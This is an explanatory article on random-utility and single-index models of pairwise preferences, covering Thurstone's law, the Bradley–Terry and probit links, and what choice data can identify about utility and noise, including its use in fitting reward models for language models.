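# Random-utility and single-index models of pairwise preferences, and what they assume about noise

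## What does a random-utility model say about a choice between two options?

A random-utility model describes choice mathematically. Each option has a utility that is the sum of a systematic part and a random part, and the option with the higher total is chosen. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1920s to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting. Economists use it to forecast which car people will buy or how they will travel to work. The same mathematics is used to rank chess players and, more recently, to turn people's comparisons of chatbot answers into a training signal.

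A person who is asked which of two answers to a question is better may pick one on Monday and the other on Thursday. The answers have not changed, and it would be odd to conclude that her values have. Random-utility models start from such reversals. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone built a theory of measurement on them in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He reasoned that if an observer judges the same pair differently on successive occasions, her inner response to each object must fluctuate. He left open whether that response was psychical, neural, chemical or electrical, because the law did not depend on it.

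### From utility to a choice probability

Write u(A) for the systematic part of the utility of answer A, and ε(A) for the idiosyncratic noise: everything that moves the judgment and that the systematic part leaves out, such as mood, lapses of attention or a phrase that happens to grate that day. The totals are u(A) + ε(A) and u(B) + ε(B), and the person picks A when the first is larger. So

P(A over B) = P( u(A) + ε(A) > u(B) + ε(B) )

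Moving the noise to one side and the systematic parts to the other gives

P(A over B) = P( ε(B) − ε(A) < u(A) − u(B) )

The right-hand side is the probability that a random quantity, the noise difference ε(B) − ε(A), falls below a fixed number. A cumulative distribution function gives exactly that probability. With F as the cumulative distribution of the noise difference, and with noise continuous enough that exact ties never happen,

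P(A over B) = F( u(A) − u(B) )

The last step implicitly assumes that the noise difference has the same distribution, F, for every pair of answers. If the distribution differed between pairs, each pair would need its own F, and the formula would barely constrain the choice probabilities.

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) applies the same equation to language models, replacing u with a reward for each response to a prompt. It derives the equation from random shocks that are independent of the prompt and of both responses. These shocks represent differences between individuals around a common average, while Thurstone's first case concerns one observer on different days, so u has a different meaning in each model even though the algebra is the same.

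Noise affects the choice only through the difference between ε(A) and ε(B), so the two terms need not be independent. For example, a reader in a generous mood may overrate both answers by the same amount, which cancels in the difference. If swapping the two options also leaves the joint distribution of the noise unchanged, then F(−t) = 1 − F(t) and F(0) = 1/2, so two options of equal systematic utility are each chosen with probability 1/2. This symmetry fails when people favour whichever option they see first. Tsukida and Gupta (2011), in *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data*, assume that this effect is absent, while Kallus suggests shuffling the order.

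### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

The derivation does not determine the shape of F. Thurstone used the normal distribution. He regarded normality for a single observer more as a definition than a hypothesis, because he spaced the psychological scale so that the responses to any one object would be normally distributed on it. He acknowledged that normality was an assumption when the responses came from a group of observers.

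He gave each object its own spread, which he called its discriminal dispersion. An ambiguous specimen that strikes the same observer very differently from one day to the next has a large one. Call the spreads σ(A) and σ(B), measured as standard deviations, and let r be the correlation between the two noises within one judgment. The difference of two jointly normal variables is again normal, and its variance is σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2rσ(A)σ(B). Hence

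P(A over B) = Φ( (u(A) − u(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2rσ(A)σ(B)) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. Thurstone wrote the law in the opposite direction, as a recipe for measurement: take the observed proportion of judgments in favour of A, look up the matching number of standard deviations, and multiply by the square root to get the distance between the two objects on the scale.

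The correlation between the two options' noise affects how often A wins. Suppose both spreads are 1 and the gap in utility is 1. A wins 76% of the time if the noise is uncorrelated, 84% if r = 0.5, because noise common to both options cancels, and 72% if r = −0.5. Thurstone described mechanisms for both signs. A tolerant mood makes both handwriting specimens seem better, which produces a positive correlation. Contrast produces a negative one, because seeing one specimen as unusually fine makes the other look worse.

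The law is unusable in its general form because each pair has its own correlation, which adds one unknown for every observed proportion. Thurstone therefore simplified it in stages. Case I assumes one observer and the same correlation r for every pair, but still requires at least five specimens, which give ten equations and nine unknowns. Case II applies the same equation to a group whose members each judge a pair once. Case III sets the correlation to zero, and *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) gives this form for judgments of qualities such as loudness or distortion. Case IV assumes the spreads differ only modestly, which makes the equation approximately linear, so it can be solved by hand.

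Case V makes all the spreads equal. With the common spread as the unit, the scale distance is 1.4142 times the looked-up number, the factor being √2, the standard deviation of the difference of two independent noises of spread 1. If one takes the spread of the difference as the unit instead, the factor disappears and

P(A over B) = Φ( u(A) − u(B) )

This is the probit model, which has the form F(u(A) − u(B)) with the same F for every pair. Thurstone thought it suitable for "rather coarse scaling" and expected Case IV to be the most useful. He wrote that the assumption of equal dispersions "should not be made without experimental test", but Tsukida and Gupta describe Case V as the most popular simplification. A companion paper, *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, illustrates the reason for Thurstone's caution. With unequal spreads, two gaps give the same 71% rate even though one is only two-thirds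 the size of the other.

### The Bradley–Terry formula and the noise behind it

The other standard model gives each option a positive strength, π(A) or π(B), and makes the chance of winning proportional to it:

P(A over B) = π(A) / (π(A) + π(B))

Setting u(A) = log π(A) and dividing top and bottom by π(A) turns this into

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

which is again a function of the utility gap alone, now the logistic function. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928; Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. A convenient property is that odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time.

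What noise would produce the logistic function? One answer is the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that statisticians meet when they study the largest of many random draws. Its standard form has the cumulative distribution exp(−exp(−x)) and the density exp(−x)·exp(−exp(−x)). Let ε(A) and ε(B) be two independent draws from it. The noise difference is below t when ε(B) is below ε(A) + t. Fixing ε(A) at a value x, taking the probability that ε(B) is below x + t, and averaging over x gives

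F(t) = ∫ exp(−exp(−(x + t))) · exp(−x) · exp(−exp(−x)) dx

with x running over the whole real line. Substitute s = exp(−x), which runs over the positive numbers and absorbs the factor exp(−x)dx. The two remaining exponentials combine:

F(t) = ∫ exp(−s(1 + exp(−t))) ds = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

The Bradley–Terry model is a random-utility model with independent standard Gumbel noise, because the difference of two such variables is logistic. Their skew cancels in the subtraction, so the distribution F of the difference is symmetric.

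The Bradley–Terry formula can also be derived without assuming random utilities. Hamilton and colleagues collect many such derivations, including ones based on axioms about how odds should combine, a maximum-entropy argument and simple scoring games. A good fit of the formula to a set of choices is therefore weak evidence that people made those choices by comparing noisy utilities.

For a worked case, let A have utility 1 more than B under this unit logistic link. Then P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 1 / 1.368, or 73%. The same number answers the question about Monday and Thursday. If the noise on the two days is independent, the person contradicts herself with probability 2 × 0.73 × 0.27, which is about 39%. A few other gaps, for comparison:

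| Utility gap | A wins | Two independent judgments disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 47% |
| 1 | 73% | 39% |
| 2 | 88% | 21% |
| 3 | 95% | 9% |

If every utility doubles and the noise scale, the number that measures the spread of the noise, doubles too, the percentages stay the same. Choices therefore reveal utility only relative to the noise scale, and the 1 in the example has no meaning apart from it.

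### Index, link and constant noise

Probit and Bradley–Terry have a common structure, and econometrics supplies the names for it. The index is the single number through which the features of a pair affect the choice, here u(A) − u(B). A single-index model is one in which the choice probability depends on those features only through the index. In Kallus's setting the prompt and the two responses may run to thousands of words, and all of their influence on the judgment still passes through one scalar. The link function is the increasing function that turns the index into a probability: F in the derivation, Φ for probit, the logistic function for Bradley–Terry. (Statisticians often use "link" for the reverse map, from probability to index, and it is in that direction that Hamilton and colleagues write the model.)

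The derivation above requires the whole distribution of the noise difference to be the same for every pair. Homoskedasticity, which people often name as the condition for a single-index model, only requires the spread to be the same. Suppose the noise difference on one prompt is normal with standard deviation 1. A second prompt contains an ambiguous instruction that judges read one way half the time and another way the rest, so the noise difference is very close to +1 or −1, and its standard deviation is also about 1. If A is better by 0.5 on both prompts, it wins 69% of the time on the first but 50% on the second, where the noise from either reading is larger than A's advantage and decides the choice. If A is better by 1.5, it wins 93% of the time on the first and practically 100% on the second. No single F can fit both prompts, even though the utility gaps and noise variances are equal.

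The model assumes that the noise is independent of the pair, not that ε(A) and ε(B) are independent of each other. The two noise terms can be correlated, as long as the correlation and everything else about the noise difference are the same for every pair.

### What the model implies about patterns of choice

Only the difference between the two options' utilities affects the predicted choice rate. Options with utilities 10 and 9 give the same choice rate as options with utilities 1 and 0, and adding a constant to the utility of every response to a prompt changes no prediction.

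The model also places the options in order on a line. In *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), this means that if A has a higher score than B, then A does better than B against every other option. The model therefore cannot represent an option that loses to most others but does unusually well against one strong option.

This ordering implies strong stochastic transitivity: if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Since F is increasing and F(0) = 1/2, a win rate of at least half means a utility gap of at least zero. The gap from A to C is the sum of the gaps from A to B and B to C, so it is at least as large as either. Because F is increasing, A's win rate over C is also at least as large as either of the other two rates. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically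 Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, note that this holds for every non-decreasing F with the symmetry F(t) = 1 − F(−t). Thurstone's fuller law, which allows separate spreads, does not guarantee strong stochastic transitivity.

Strong stochastic transitivity is much weaker than the model that implies it. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least 73% of the time, whereas Bradley–Terry fixes the rate at 88%. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) nests these assumptions from narrowest to broadest. Bradley–Terry and Thurstone's equal-spread model belong to the class of all models of the form F(u(A) − u(B)), and every model in that class satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. Strong transitivity implies the moderate version, where A must beat C at a rate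 no lower than the smaller of the other two, and the moderate version implies the weak one, where A need only beat C at least half the time.

Even with F left free, the utility-gap form imposes constraints that transitivity does not. Suppose the gap between options 1 and 2 is larger than the gap between options 3 and 4. Adding the gap between 2 and 3 to both shows that the gap between 1 and 3 must be larger than the gap between 2 and 4. Shah and colleagues construct a hypothetical case with four cars that breaks this rule while obeying strong stochastic transitivity. Car 1 beats car 2 in 6 of 8 comparisons and car 3 beats car 4 in 5 of 8, yet car 1 beats car 3 in 7 of 8 while car 2 beats car 4 every time. No model that gives each car a single utility can reproduce these results, whatever F is. Buyers would choose this way if they normally went by comfort but always took the more economical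 car once the difference in fuel economy reached 10 kilometres per litre.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

A reward model puts a learned function in the place of u. As Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction, developers add a small output layer to a language model so that it returns one score r(x, y) for a response y to a prompt x, and they assume that people choose between responses according to the Bradley–Terry formula with r as the utility. Maximum likelihood then means picking the parameters under which the recorded choices are most probable, which is the same as minimizing the average over all comparisons of

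−log( 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)))) )

The loss on a comparison is 0.31 when the chosen response scores one point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 when it scores one point lower, so training raises the scores of chosen responses relative to those of rejected ones. This loss uses the same logistic link and unit noise scale for every prompt and every judge.

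## What can comparisons reveal about utility, and what can they not?

Suppose unlimited judgments gave the exact choice rate for every pair of answers. Whether those rates would determine the underlying utilities is a question of identification, which econometricians separate from the question of how large a sample is needed. *Nonparametric Identification* (Matzkin, 2021) defines identification through observational equivalence. Two values of a quantity are observationally equivalent if the model can generate the same distribution of data with either, so more data cannot distinguish them. The data identify the quantity if no other value is observationally equivalent to the true one.

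Researchers who infer rewards from choices often don't try to recover the exact utilities. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a preference model identifiable if an infinite, exhaustive set of preferences is enough to infer a reward function that makes the same behaviour optimal as the true one does. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which behaviour is optimal.

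### The missing zero and the missing unit

Adding the same constant to every utility does not change any choice, so Matzkin concludes that choices identify only utility differences. For simplicity, she sets the utility of one option to zero.

In feedback on language models, judges normally compare two responses to the same prompt, so the constant can vary from prompt to prompt. The comparisons can therefore show which response is better, but not whether either is good. Suppose two answers to a medical question have utilities 3 and 2, while two poems written for another prompt have utilities −5 and −6. Under the unit logistic link, the better response wins 73% of the time in both cases. This would still be true if the poems had utilities 103 and 102.

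*ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes a way to learn reward models from preference strength, adds that utilities are comparable only between items, or features of items, connected by similar training comparisons. A reward model still scores every poem and every medical answer because it is a function of features that responses share, so a weight learned from poems also applies to medical answers. But a feature that is the same for both responses to a prompt, such as the topic, cancels out when they are compared. If the model added five points to everything about poetry, comparing responses to the same prompt would not reveal the error.

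Comparisons do not determine the unit of utility either. Suppose one judge prefers A to B 88% of the time and another does so 73% of the time. If both have a noise scale of 1, the logistic link gives the first judge a utility gap of 2 and the second a gap of 1. The same rates fit a gap of 1 for both judges if the first has half the noise. We cannot distinguish a stronger preference from a steadier judgment using choices alone, because choice probabilities depend only on the ratio of the utility gap to the noise scale.

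*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that preferences determine neither the zero nor the unit of the reward scale in a model with normal noise, where each response has its own mean reward and standard deviation. If responses are compared only within a prompt, the factor that rescales means and standard deviations together can also differ between prompts. The Bradley–Terry model fixes the noise distribution, including its scale, so only an additive constant remains undetermined. Setting the noise scale to 1 everywhere chooses a unit, but it also assumes that the judges' noise has the same scale everywhere, which may be false.

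With a constant noise scale, the ratio of one utility gap to another does not depend on the choice of zero or unit. Similarly, if today's warming was twice yesterday's in Celsius, it was also twice yesterday's in Fahrenheit, even though the two scales have different zeros and units. Economists call utility cardinal when the relative sizes of its differences are meaningful, and ordinal when only the ranking is.

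### Utility gaps under a known link

With a known, strictly increasing link, one can recover the utility gap by inverting it:

u(A) − u(B) = F⁻¹( P(A over B) )

A choice rate of 70% corresponds to a utility gap of 0.85 under the unit logistic link and 0.52 under the standard normal link. These numbers are in different units, so the difference between them does not by itself imply different utilities.

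This inversion works only because judges are inconsistent. A judge without noise would always choose the better answer, whether it was slightly or much better, so her choices would reveal only a ranking. With noise, the size of the utility gap affects how often she picks the worse answer. Converting that frequency into a gap requires a noise distribution, so the cardinal information depends on the assumed F as well as on the data.

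Most methods for learning from preferences make this conversion somewhere. Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, observe that almost all algorithms in the literature use the link explicitly, so they do not apply when it is unknown. They consider it "difficult, if not impossible" to recover the true reward without the link, and their method estimates only the sign of a reward difference. Their pessimism is justified when there are only a few options, as a small example shows.

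### Three options and two incompatible scales

Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and A beats C 80% of the time. These rates fit two quite different sets of utilities:

| Comparison | Choice rate | Gap with an even link | Gap with an uneven link |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| B over C | 70% | 2 | 10 |
| A over C | 80% | 3 | 11 |

The even link is the straight line F(t) = 0.5 + 0.1t for t between −5 and 5, which corresponds to a noise difference spread uniformly over that interval. The uneven link rises from 50% at a gap of 0 to 60% at 1, 70% at 10, and 80% at 11. Both links are increasing, give 50% at a gap of zero, and can be extended symmetrically to negative gaps. Further judgments on these three pairs would not favour one link over the other, however many were collected.

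Gaps of 1 and 1.1 would also fit, as would gaps of 1 and a million. An increasing link only requires a higher choice rate to correspond to a larger gap, so we can infer from the data that the gap between A and B is positive and smaller than the gap between B and C. The gap between A and C is the largest because it is the sum of those two.

The ambiguity matters for any decision that involves an average, because two utility scales that fit the same choice rates can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a developer must choose between a system that always gives answer B and a system that gives A 80% of the time and C otherwise. Set the utility of C to zero. On the even scale, B is worth 2 and the mixture is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, so the mixture is better. On the uneven scale, B is worth 10 and the mixture is worth 0.8 × 11 = 8.8, so B is better.

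Matzkin gives a general theorem for models in which both the index and the link that turns it into an outcome are unknown. When the noise is independent of the features and at least one feature varies continuously, two index functions are observationally equivalent exactly when one is a continuous, strictly increasing transformation of the other. Such a transformation g can't be detected, because applying the inverse of g inside the link cancels it.

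The uneven link may look contrived, and a modest assumption about the noise would rule it out. Suppose the distribution of the noise difference is symmetric with a single peak at zero, like the normal and the logistic. Then the link never gets steeper as the gap grows. Let g be the gap between A and B, and h the gap between B and C. The link rises by 10 percentage points over each of three intervals: 0 to g, g to h, and h to h + g. The first and last intervals have the same length and the same rise, so the slope must be constant across all three. The middle interval must therefore also have length g, which makes h exactly 2g.

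That exact answer depends on the round numbers. If A beat C 78% of the time, which is roughly what both Bradley–Terry and probit predict from the other two rates, the same argument would put h between 2g and 2.25g. A single peak is also an assumption about the judges, and the ambiguous instruction described earlier would violate it.

### How a richer set of options restores the scale

A fourth option, D, can settle the question without any assumption about peaks. Suppose B beats D 60% of the time and D beats C 60% of the time. A also beats B 60% of the time, so under any strictly increasing link the gaps from A to B, from B to D and from D to C are equal. The gap from B to C is therefore twice the gap from A to B, which agrees with the even scale and rules out the uneven one.

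If the two new rates had been 65%, the steps from B to D and from D to C would each have been larger than the step from A to B. The gap from B to C would then have been more than twice the gap from A to B, which would rule out the even scale but leave a range of others. Adding more options adds equalities and inequalities, which narrow the range. Gerard Debreu's *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* is a forerunner of this approach, which uses choice frequencies to measure differences in utility.

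In general, let t*(A,B) be the true utility gap and t(A,B) the gap in some rival account that reproduces every choice rate with its own increasing link. Pairs with equal choice rates have equal gaps in both accounts, and a higher rate means a larger gap in both. So some increasing function m converts the rival gaps into the true ones: t* = m(t). But utility gaps also add up. The gap from A to C is the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C, in both accounts. Therefore

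m( t(A,B) + t(B,C) ) = m( t(A,B) ) + m( t(B,C) )

This is Cauchy's functional equation, m(s + t) = m(s) + m(t). If it holds for all gaps in an interval around zero, then m(2t) = 2m(t), m(3t) = 3m(t), and so on within that interval. The same holds for fractions of t, so the value of m at one gap determines its value at every rational multiple of that gap in the interval. Since m is increasing, its values at the irrational multiples are determined too. The only solutions are m(t) = a·t, so the rival account differs from the true one only in its unit.

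When the set contains just A, B and C, the equation has to hold only once. The function from the even scale to the uneven one converts 1 to 1, 2 to 10 and 3 to 11, which satisfies the equation because 1 + 10 = 11. Adding D would make it fail, because the gap from B to C would then consist of two steps of 1 and would have to convert to 2 instead of 10.

Kallus turns this argument into a theorem about language models. His Theorem 3 requires a sufficiently varied collection of prompts and responses. Take any candidate index, any gap within its range and any small second gap that keeps the total within range. There must be a prompt with three responses that are separated by those two gaps in succession, and the data must cover all three pairs. If the indices are also bounded and the comparisons cover the responses that the reference policy can produce, then any candidate that fits the choice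 rates as well as the truth satisfies

r*(x, y) = a·r(x, y) + b(x)

where r* is the true reward of response y to prompt x, and r is the candidate's. There is one unit a for all prompts and a separate constant b(x) for each. Two possible responses would not be enough, because the only constraint on m would then be that swapping the responses reverses the sign of the gap.

The necessary gaps can come from different prompts. One prompt can provide a triple with gaps of 1 and 0.1, and another a triple with gaps of 2 and 0.1. We can pool them because the link is the same for every prompt. The shared link also makes the sizes of gaps comparable across prompts, even though nobody has compared responses to different prompts. This inference would fail if the noise were wider on some prompts than on others.

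So Zhang and Ying's pessimistic conclusion does not hold for every data set with an unknown link, but the conditions for doing better are demanding. A developer cannot verify Theorem 3's requirement from the data alone, because it concerns every candidate in the model class. Exact choice rates are also an idealization. *ResponseRank* points out that the items in human feedback are typically unique prompt–response pairs, so the choice rate for any one pair must be inferred from similar pairs. Kallus describes the true index as generally unidentifiable and assumes only that the remaining ambiguity does not affect the policy he wants to learn.

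### What different assumptions about the noise identify

These results all assume that the noise has the same distribution for every pair. In 1988 the econometrician Charles Manski examined weaker and stronger assumptions for binary choices with a linear index, in which each feature contributes to utility at a constant rate. If answer A exceeds answer B by p in accuracy and by q in length, the utility gap is v·p + w·q, and A wins when this gap is larger than the noise difference.

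Manski took the distribution of the noise, given the features, to be continuous and strictly increasing. He then compared five restrictions on how that distribution may vary with the features:

| Restriction on the noise | What choice rates identify | Variation in the features that this requires |
|---|---|---|
| Mean independence: the average noise is the same for every pair | Nothing about the weights | No amount helps |
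| Quantile independence: one quantile, such as the median, is the same for every pair | The weights up to scale | Rich |
| Index sufficiency: the noise distribution depends on the features only through the index | The feature weights up to scale and sign | Rich |
| Statistical independence: the whole distribution is the same for every pair | Everything that quantile independence and index sufficiency identify | Rich |
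| Statistical independence with a known distribution | The weights, including their scale | No feature is an exact linear combination of the others |

Mean independence, the assumption that the noise averages zero at every value of the features, is sufficient when the outcome is a measured number. Matzkin shows that if such an outcome equals an unknown continuous function of the features plus noise of this kind, then the average outcome identifies the function. The assumption is not sufficient when the outcome is a choice. A choice records only which total was larger, so a few very large errors can balance many small ones without affecting the outcome.

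If A beats B 70% of the time, B could still be better by one unit of utility. Suppose the noise favours A by 2 in 70% of judgments, enough to outweigh B's advantage, and favours B by about 4.67 in the other 30%. The noise then averages zero, because 0.7 × 2 is about 0.3 × 4.67. One can construct such noise separately for every pair and for any choice of weights, so mean independence does not identify even which answer is better.

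A median of zero rules this out, because the noise is then equally likely to favour either side, and A wins more than half of the comparisons exactly when its utility is higher. The width and shape of the noise can still change from pair to pair, as long as the median stays at zero. With a linear index, the pairs on which judges split evenly lie on the line v·p + w·q = 0. If judges split evenly whenever A has one more unit of accuracy and two more units of length, then v = −2w, so a unit of accuracy changes utility twice as much as a unit of length, in the opposite direction. The choices on either side of the line show which of the two raises utility. They don't determine the overall scale of the weights, since doubling both leaves the line where it was.

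Locating that line exactly requires rich variation in the features. If accuracy and length took only a few values, one could tilt the line slightly without moving any observed pair to the other side. It is enough that no feature is redundant and that one feature with a nonzero weight can take any real value, whatever the values of the others.

Index sufficiency makes it possible to use more of the data than just the even splits. All pairs with the same index have the same choice rate, so the lines of constant choice rate are parallel, and their direction gives the ratio of the weights. But the noise distribution may change with the index, possibly so much that A wins less often as its utility advantage grows, so reversing the signs of both weights fits the data equally well. Index sufficiency therefore gives a single-index model but doesn't guarantee an increasing link. Full statistical independence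 does guarantee one, because the noise distribution is then the same for every pair.

If the noise distribution is known, the weights can be recovered without rich variation in the attributes. Suppose A wins 88% of the time when it is one unit more accurate and equally long, and 73% of the time when it is also one unit longer. Under the unit logistic link, the accuracy weight v is 2 and v + w = 1, so the length weight w is −1. The two rates determine both weights, with the scale set by the assumed unit of noise. With an unknown but constant link, the same rates would show only that accuracy helps, length hurts, and a unit of length hurts less than a unit of accuracy helps.

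### Why the median is enough for a linear index but not for a flexible one

A median restriction is appealing for human feedback because it allows some pairs to be much harder to judge than others. But reward models are not linear in a few known features, and Kallus explains why the result does not carry over to them. When the median is the only restriction, comparisons cannot distinguish the true index from any other index that has the same sign on every pair. If A beats B 60% of the time, the utility gap could be 10 with wide noise on that pair, or 0.1 with narrow noise.

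A common link ruled out a gap of 10 between A and B together with a gap of 1 between B and C, because A and B had the lower choice rate and so had to have the smaller gap. If we assume only a zero median, these gaps are possible. The choices still rank A above B and B above C, but they contain no information about distances.

In the linear case the sign was enough because changing the ratio of the weights rotates the dividing line, and with rich variation in the features this puts some pairs on the wrong side. A flexible function can change in just one place, for example by raising the utility of an already excellent answer without altering the order of any two answers. Kallus notes that utility is not identified up to scale in any class of functions that permits such local changes.

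So under a median restriction, the cardinal information comes from linearity, the assumption that an extra unit of accuracy is worth the same in every answer. Matzkin warns that if one can establish identification only under a particular functional form, it is unclear how robust the estimates are.

### Identification without a formula for utility or noise

If the noise is independent of the features, the systematic function need not be linear to be identified. *Nonparametric and Distribution-Free Estimation of the Binary Threshold Crossing and the Binary Choice Models* (Matzkin, 1992) proves that binary choices can identify both the systematic function and the noise distribution without assuming a parametric form for either. It also constructs a maximum-likelihood estimator of both and shows that it converges to the truth as the sample grows.

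A model that doesn't specify a formula for the systematic function still needs assumptions, because the data cannot distinguish a function from its increasing transformations. The model must be restricted to a set of functions in which no two are increasing transformations of each other. The index terms for Matzkin's 1992 paper include monotonicity, concavity and homogeneity of degree one. Homogeneity means that multiplying every feature by a positive number multiplies the systematic function by the same number. If a function h and its transformation g(h) are both homogeneous, then g(λt) = λ·g(t) for every positive λ. Setting t = 1 gives g(λ) = λ·g(1), so on positive values g can only change the unit. Concavity alone would not restrict g this much, because an increasing concave transformation of a concave function is still concave.

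*Restrictions of economic theory in nonparametric methods* (Matzkin, 1994) surveys how restrictions from an economic model can replace parametric formulas. Homogeneity, one such restriction, may be reasonable when the features are quantities such as the cost and duration of a journey, where doubling both could plausibly double the burden, but it is hard to say what doubling every feature of an essay would mean.

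Kallus mentions another possibility, fixing the shape of the distribution of utility gaps across the whole data set. An increasing transformation that stretched some gaps relative to others would change that shape, so only the unit is left undetermined. This works for flexible functions, but it requires knowing how often large and small differences in quality occur among the responses. The additivity of gaps requires no such knowledge, provided that each response has a single utility and one link holds for every prompt.

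## How much does the shape of the noise distribution matter?

Most people who fit these models choose a link instead of estimating one, usually the logistic or the normal. The choice makes almost no difference to predictions when every comparison is fairly close, but it matters a great deal when some options nearly always win.

### Logistic and normal noise compared

The logistic and normal links measure utility in different units, so a fair way to compare them is to fix two choice rates and compute a third under each link. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. Under the logistic link the odds multiply, so odds of 7 to 3 for each pair give A odds of 49 to 9 over C, and A beats C 84.5% of the time. Under the normal link, 70% corresponds to a utility gap of 0.524, and doubling that gap gives 85.3%.

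If both rates are 95%, the logistic odds are 19 × 19 = 361 to 1, so C beats A once in 362 comparisons. The normal link puts the figure at about once in 2,000. The table gives the chance that C beats A for several starting rates:

| A over B, and B over C | Logistic | Normal | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30.8% | 30.6% | 32.0% |
| 70% | 15.5% | 14.7% | 18.0% |
| 80% | 5.9% | 4.6% | 8.0% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
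| 95% | 0.28% | 0.05% | 0.50% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 0.00016% | 0.02% |

The last column uses the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls exponentially on both sides. Yellott (1977) shows in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* that this link reproduces Richard Dawkins's 1969 model of animal choice.

The logistic and normal links diverge because their tails shrink at different rates. With logistic noise, once the gap is large, each further unit divides the chance of a reversal by about 2.7. With normal noise, the divisor keeps growing. It is 7 when the gap goes from 1 to 2, 17 from 2 to 3, and 43 from 3 to 4. Rescaling the logistic gap by 1.7 keeps the two curves within one percentage point of each other, but an error of one point, though small for a rate of 60%, is very large for a reversal rate of 0.05%.

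Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, list several other links, including the Cauchy. Its tails are so heavy that if A beats B 95% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time, C would still beat A once in 40 comparisons. They consider Bradley–Terry and probit often the most accurate when utilities are close. Links are also hardest to tell apart when utilities are close.

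The tails of the noise distribution affect the inferred utilities as well as the predictions. The inferred utility gap for a pair that judges decide the same way 99% of the time is 5.4 times as large as for a 70% pair under the logistic link, and 4.4 times as large under the normal link. This difference can reverse a decision. Suppose B beats C 70% of the time, A beats C 99% of the time, and nobody has compared A with B. With the utility of C set to zero, a system that gives A 20% of the time and C otherwise has an expected utility of 0.92 under the logistic link, compared with 0.85 for a system that always gives B. Under the normal link, the first system has an expected utility of 0.47 and the second 0.52.

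### Can choice data tell the links apart?

Stern's *A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models* (1990) places the logit and probit links in one family. Two players score points at random, each at a constant rate, and the first to reach r points wins. The time a player needs to score r points has a gamma distribution with shape r. When r = 1, each player's chance of winning is proportional to their scoring rate, which is the Bradley–Terry formula. As r grows, each player's time becomes a sum of many independent waits, and the model approaches probit. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A's chance against C is 84.9% when r = 2, and it ranges only from 84.5% to 85.3% across the whole family.

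Hamilton and colleagues write that the fitted logistic and normal models are "usually very similar", citing Chambers and Cox (1967) and Stern (1992). Similarly, Yellott reports that Dawkins's model, Bradley–Terry and Thurstone's Case V all fit a large body of Dawkins's pairwise comparisons very well.

A standard power calculation gives the amount of data needed to tell the two links apart. Suppose an experimenter already knows the rates for A over B and B over C exactly, and wants an 80% chance of rejecting the logistic link at the 5% level if the normal link is true. If both rates are 60%, she needs more than 700,000 judgments of A against C. If both are 70%, she needs about 16,000, or about 36,000 judgments of each of the three pairs if she has to estimate all the rates. If both are 90%, about 1,500 judgments of A against C are enough, because the logistic link then predicts 19 choices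 of C over A and the normal link predicts 8.

Careless judgments also show up in those rare reversals. *Model inference for ranking from pairwise comparisons* (Sánchez Catalina and Cantwell, 2025) describes a link that mixes a logistic curve with a share of coin tosses. Suppose A is observed to beat B 95% of the time, and B to beat C 95% of the time. If 4% of judgments are coin tosses, this link implies that C beats A about once in 48 comparisons, compared with once in 362 if there are no coin tosses. A small share of coin tosses therefore matters more here than the choice between logistic and normal noise.

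Sánchez Catalina and Cantwell also use the data to infer the function that turns strengths into winning probabilities. They fit it with smooth polynomials and with a small neural network, and both methods recovered the true function in simulations of 1,024 players with 64 matches each. On 11 real data sets the two methods agreed closely, but the functions differed between fields. Four sets of dominance contests between animals gave similar functions. Five sets of human games gave a different shape, and two sets on academic hiring gave functions more like those for the animals.

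This is evidence against one universal curve, but it doesn't isolate the shape of the noise, because the inferred function can depend on both strengths separately. A random-utility model with constant noise allows it to depend only on their difference. The function also can't be identified without further restrictions, so the paper either assumes that it is smooth or penalizes complicated networks.

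Sánchez Catalina and Cantwell compared the two models on men's tennis. Flavio Cobolli had an erratic 2024 season, beating strong players and losing to weak ones, so he could have been a strong player with bad luck or a weaker one with good luck. The inferred function gave his skill a distribution with several peaks, whereas Bradley–Terry can only produce one peak because its likelihood is log-concave. The two models roughly agreed on his average skill. The study reports better predictions from the inferred function, good enough to overcome a bookmaker's profit margin.

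### What singles out the Gumbel distribution

Independent Gumbel noise produces the logistic link, but R. Duncan Luce arrived at the same choice probabilities in 1959 without mentioning noise. His choice axiom concerns what happens when someone removes options from a menu. The probabilities of the remaining options must keep their proportions and simply scale up until they add to one. If a person chooses A twice as often as B from a menu of ten, she must also choose A twice as often when only A and B are left. The axiom holds exactly when every option has a positive strength v and

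P(A from the set S) = v(A) / (sum of v over all options in S)

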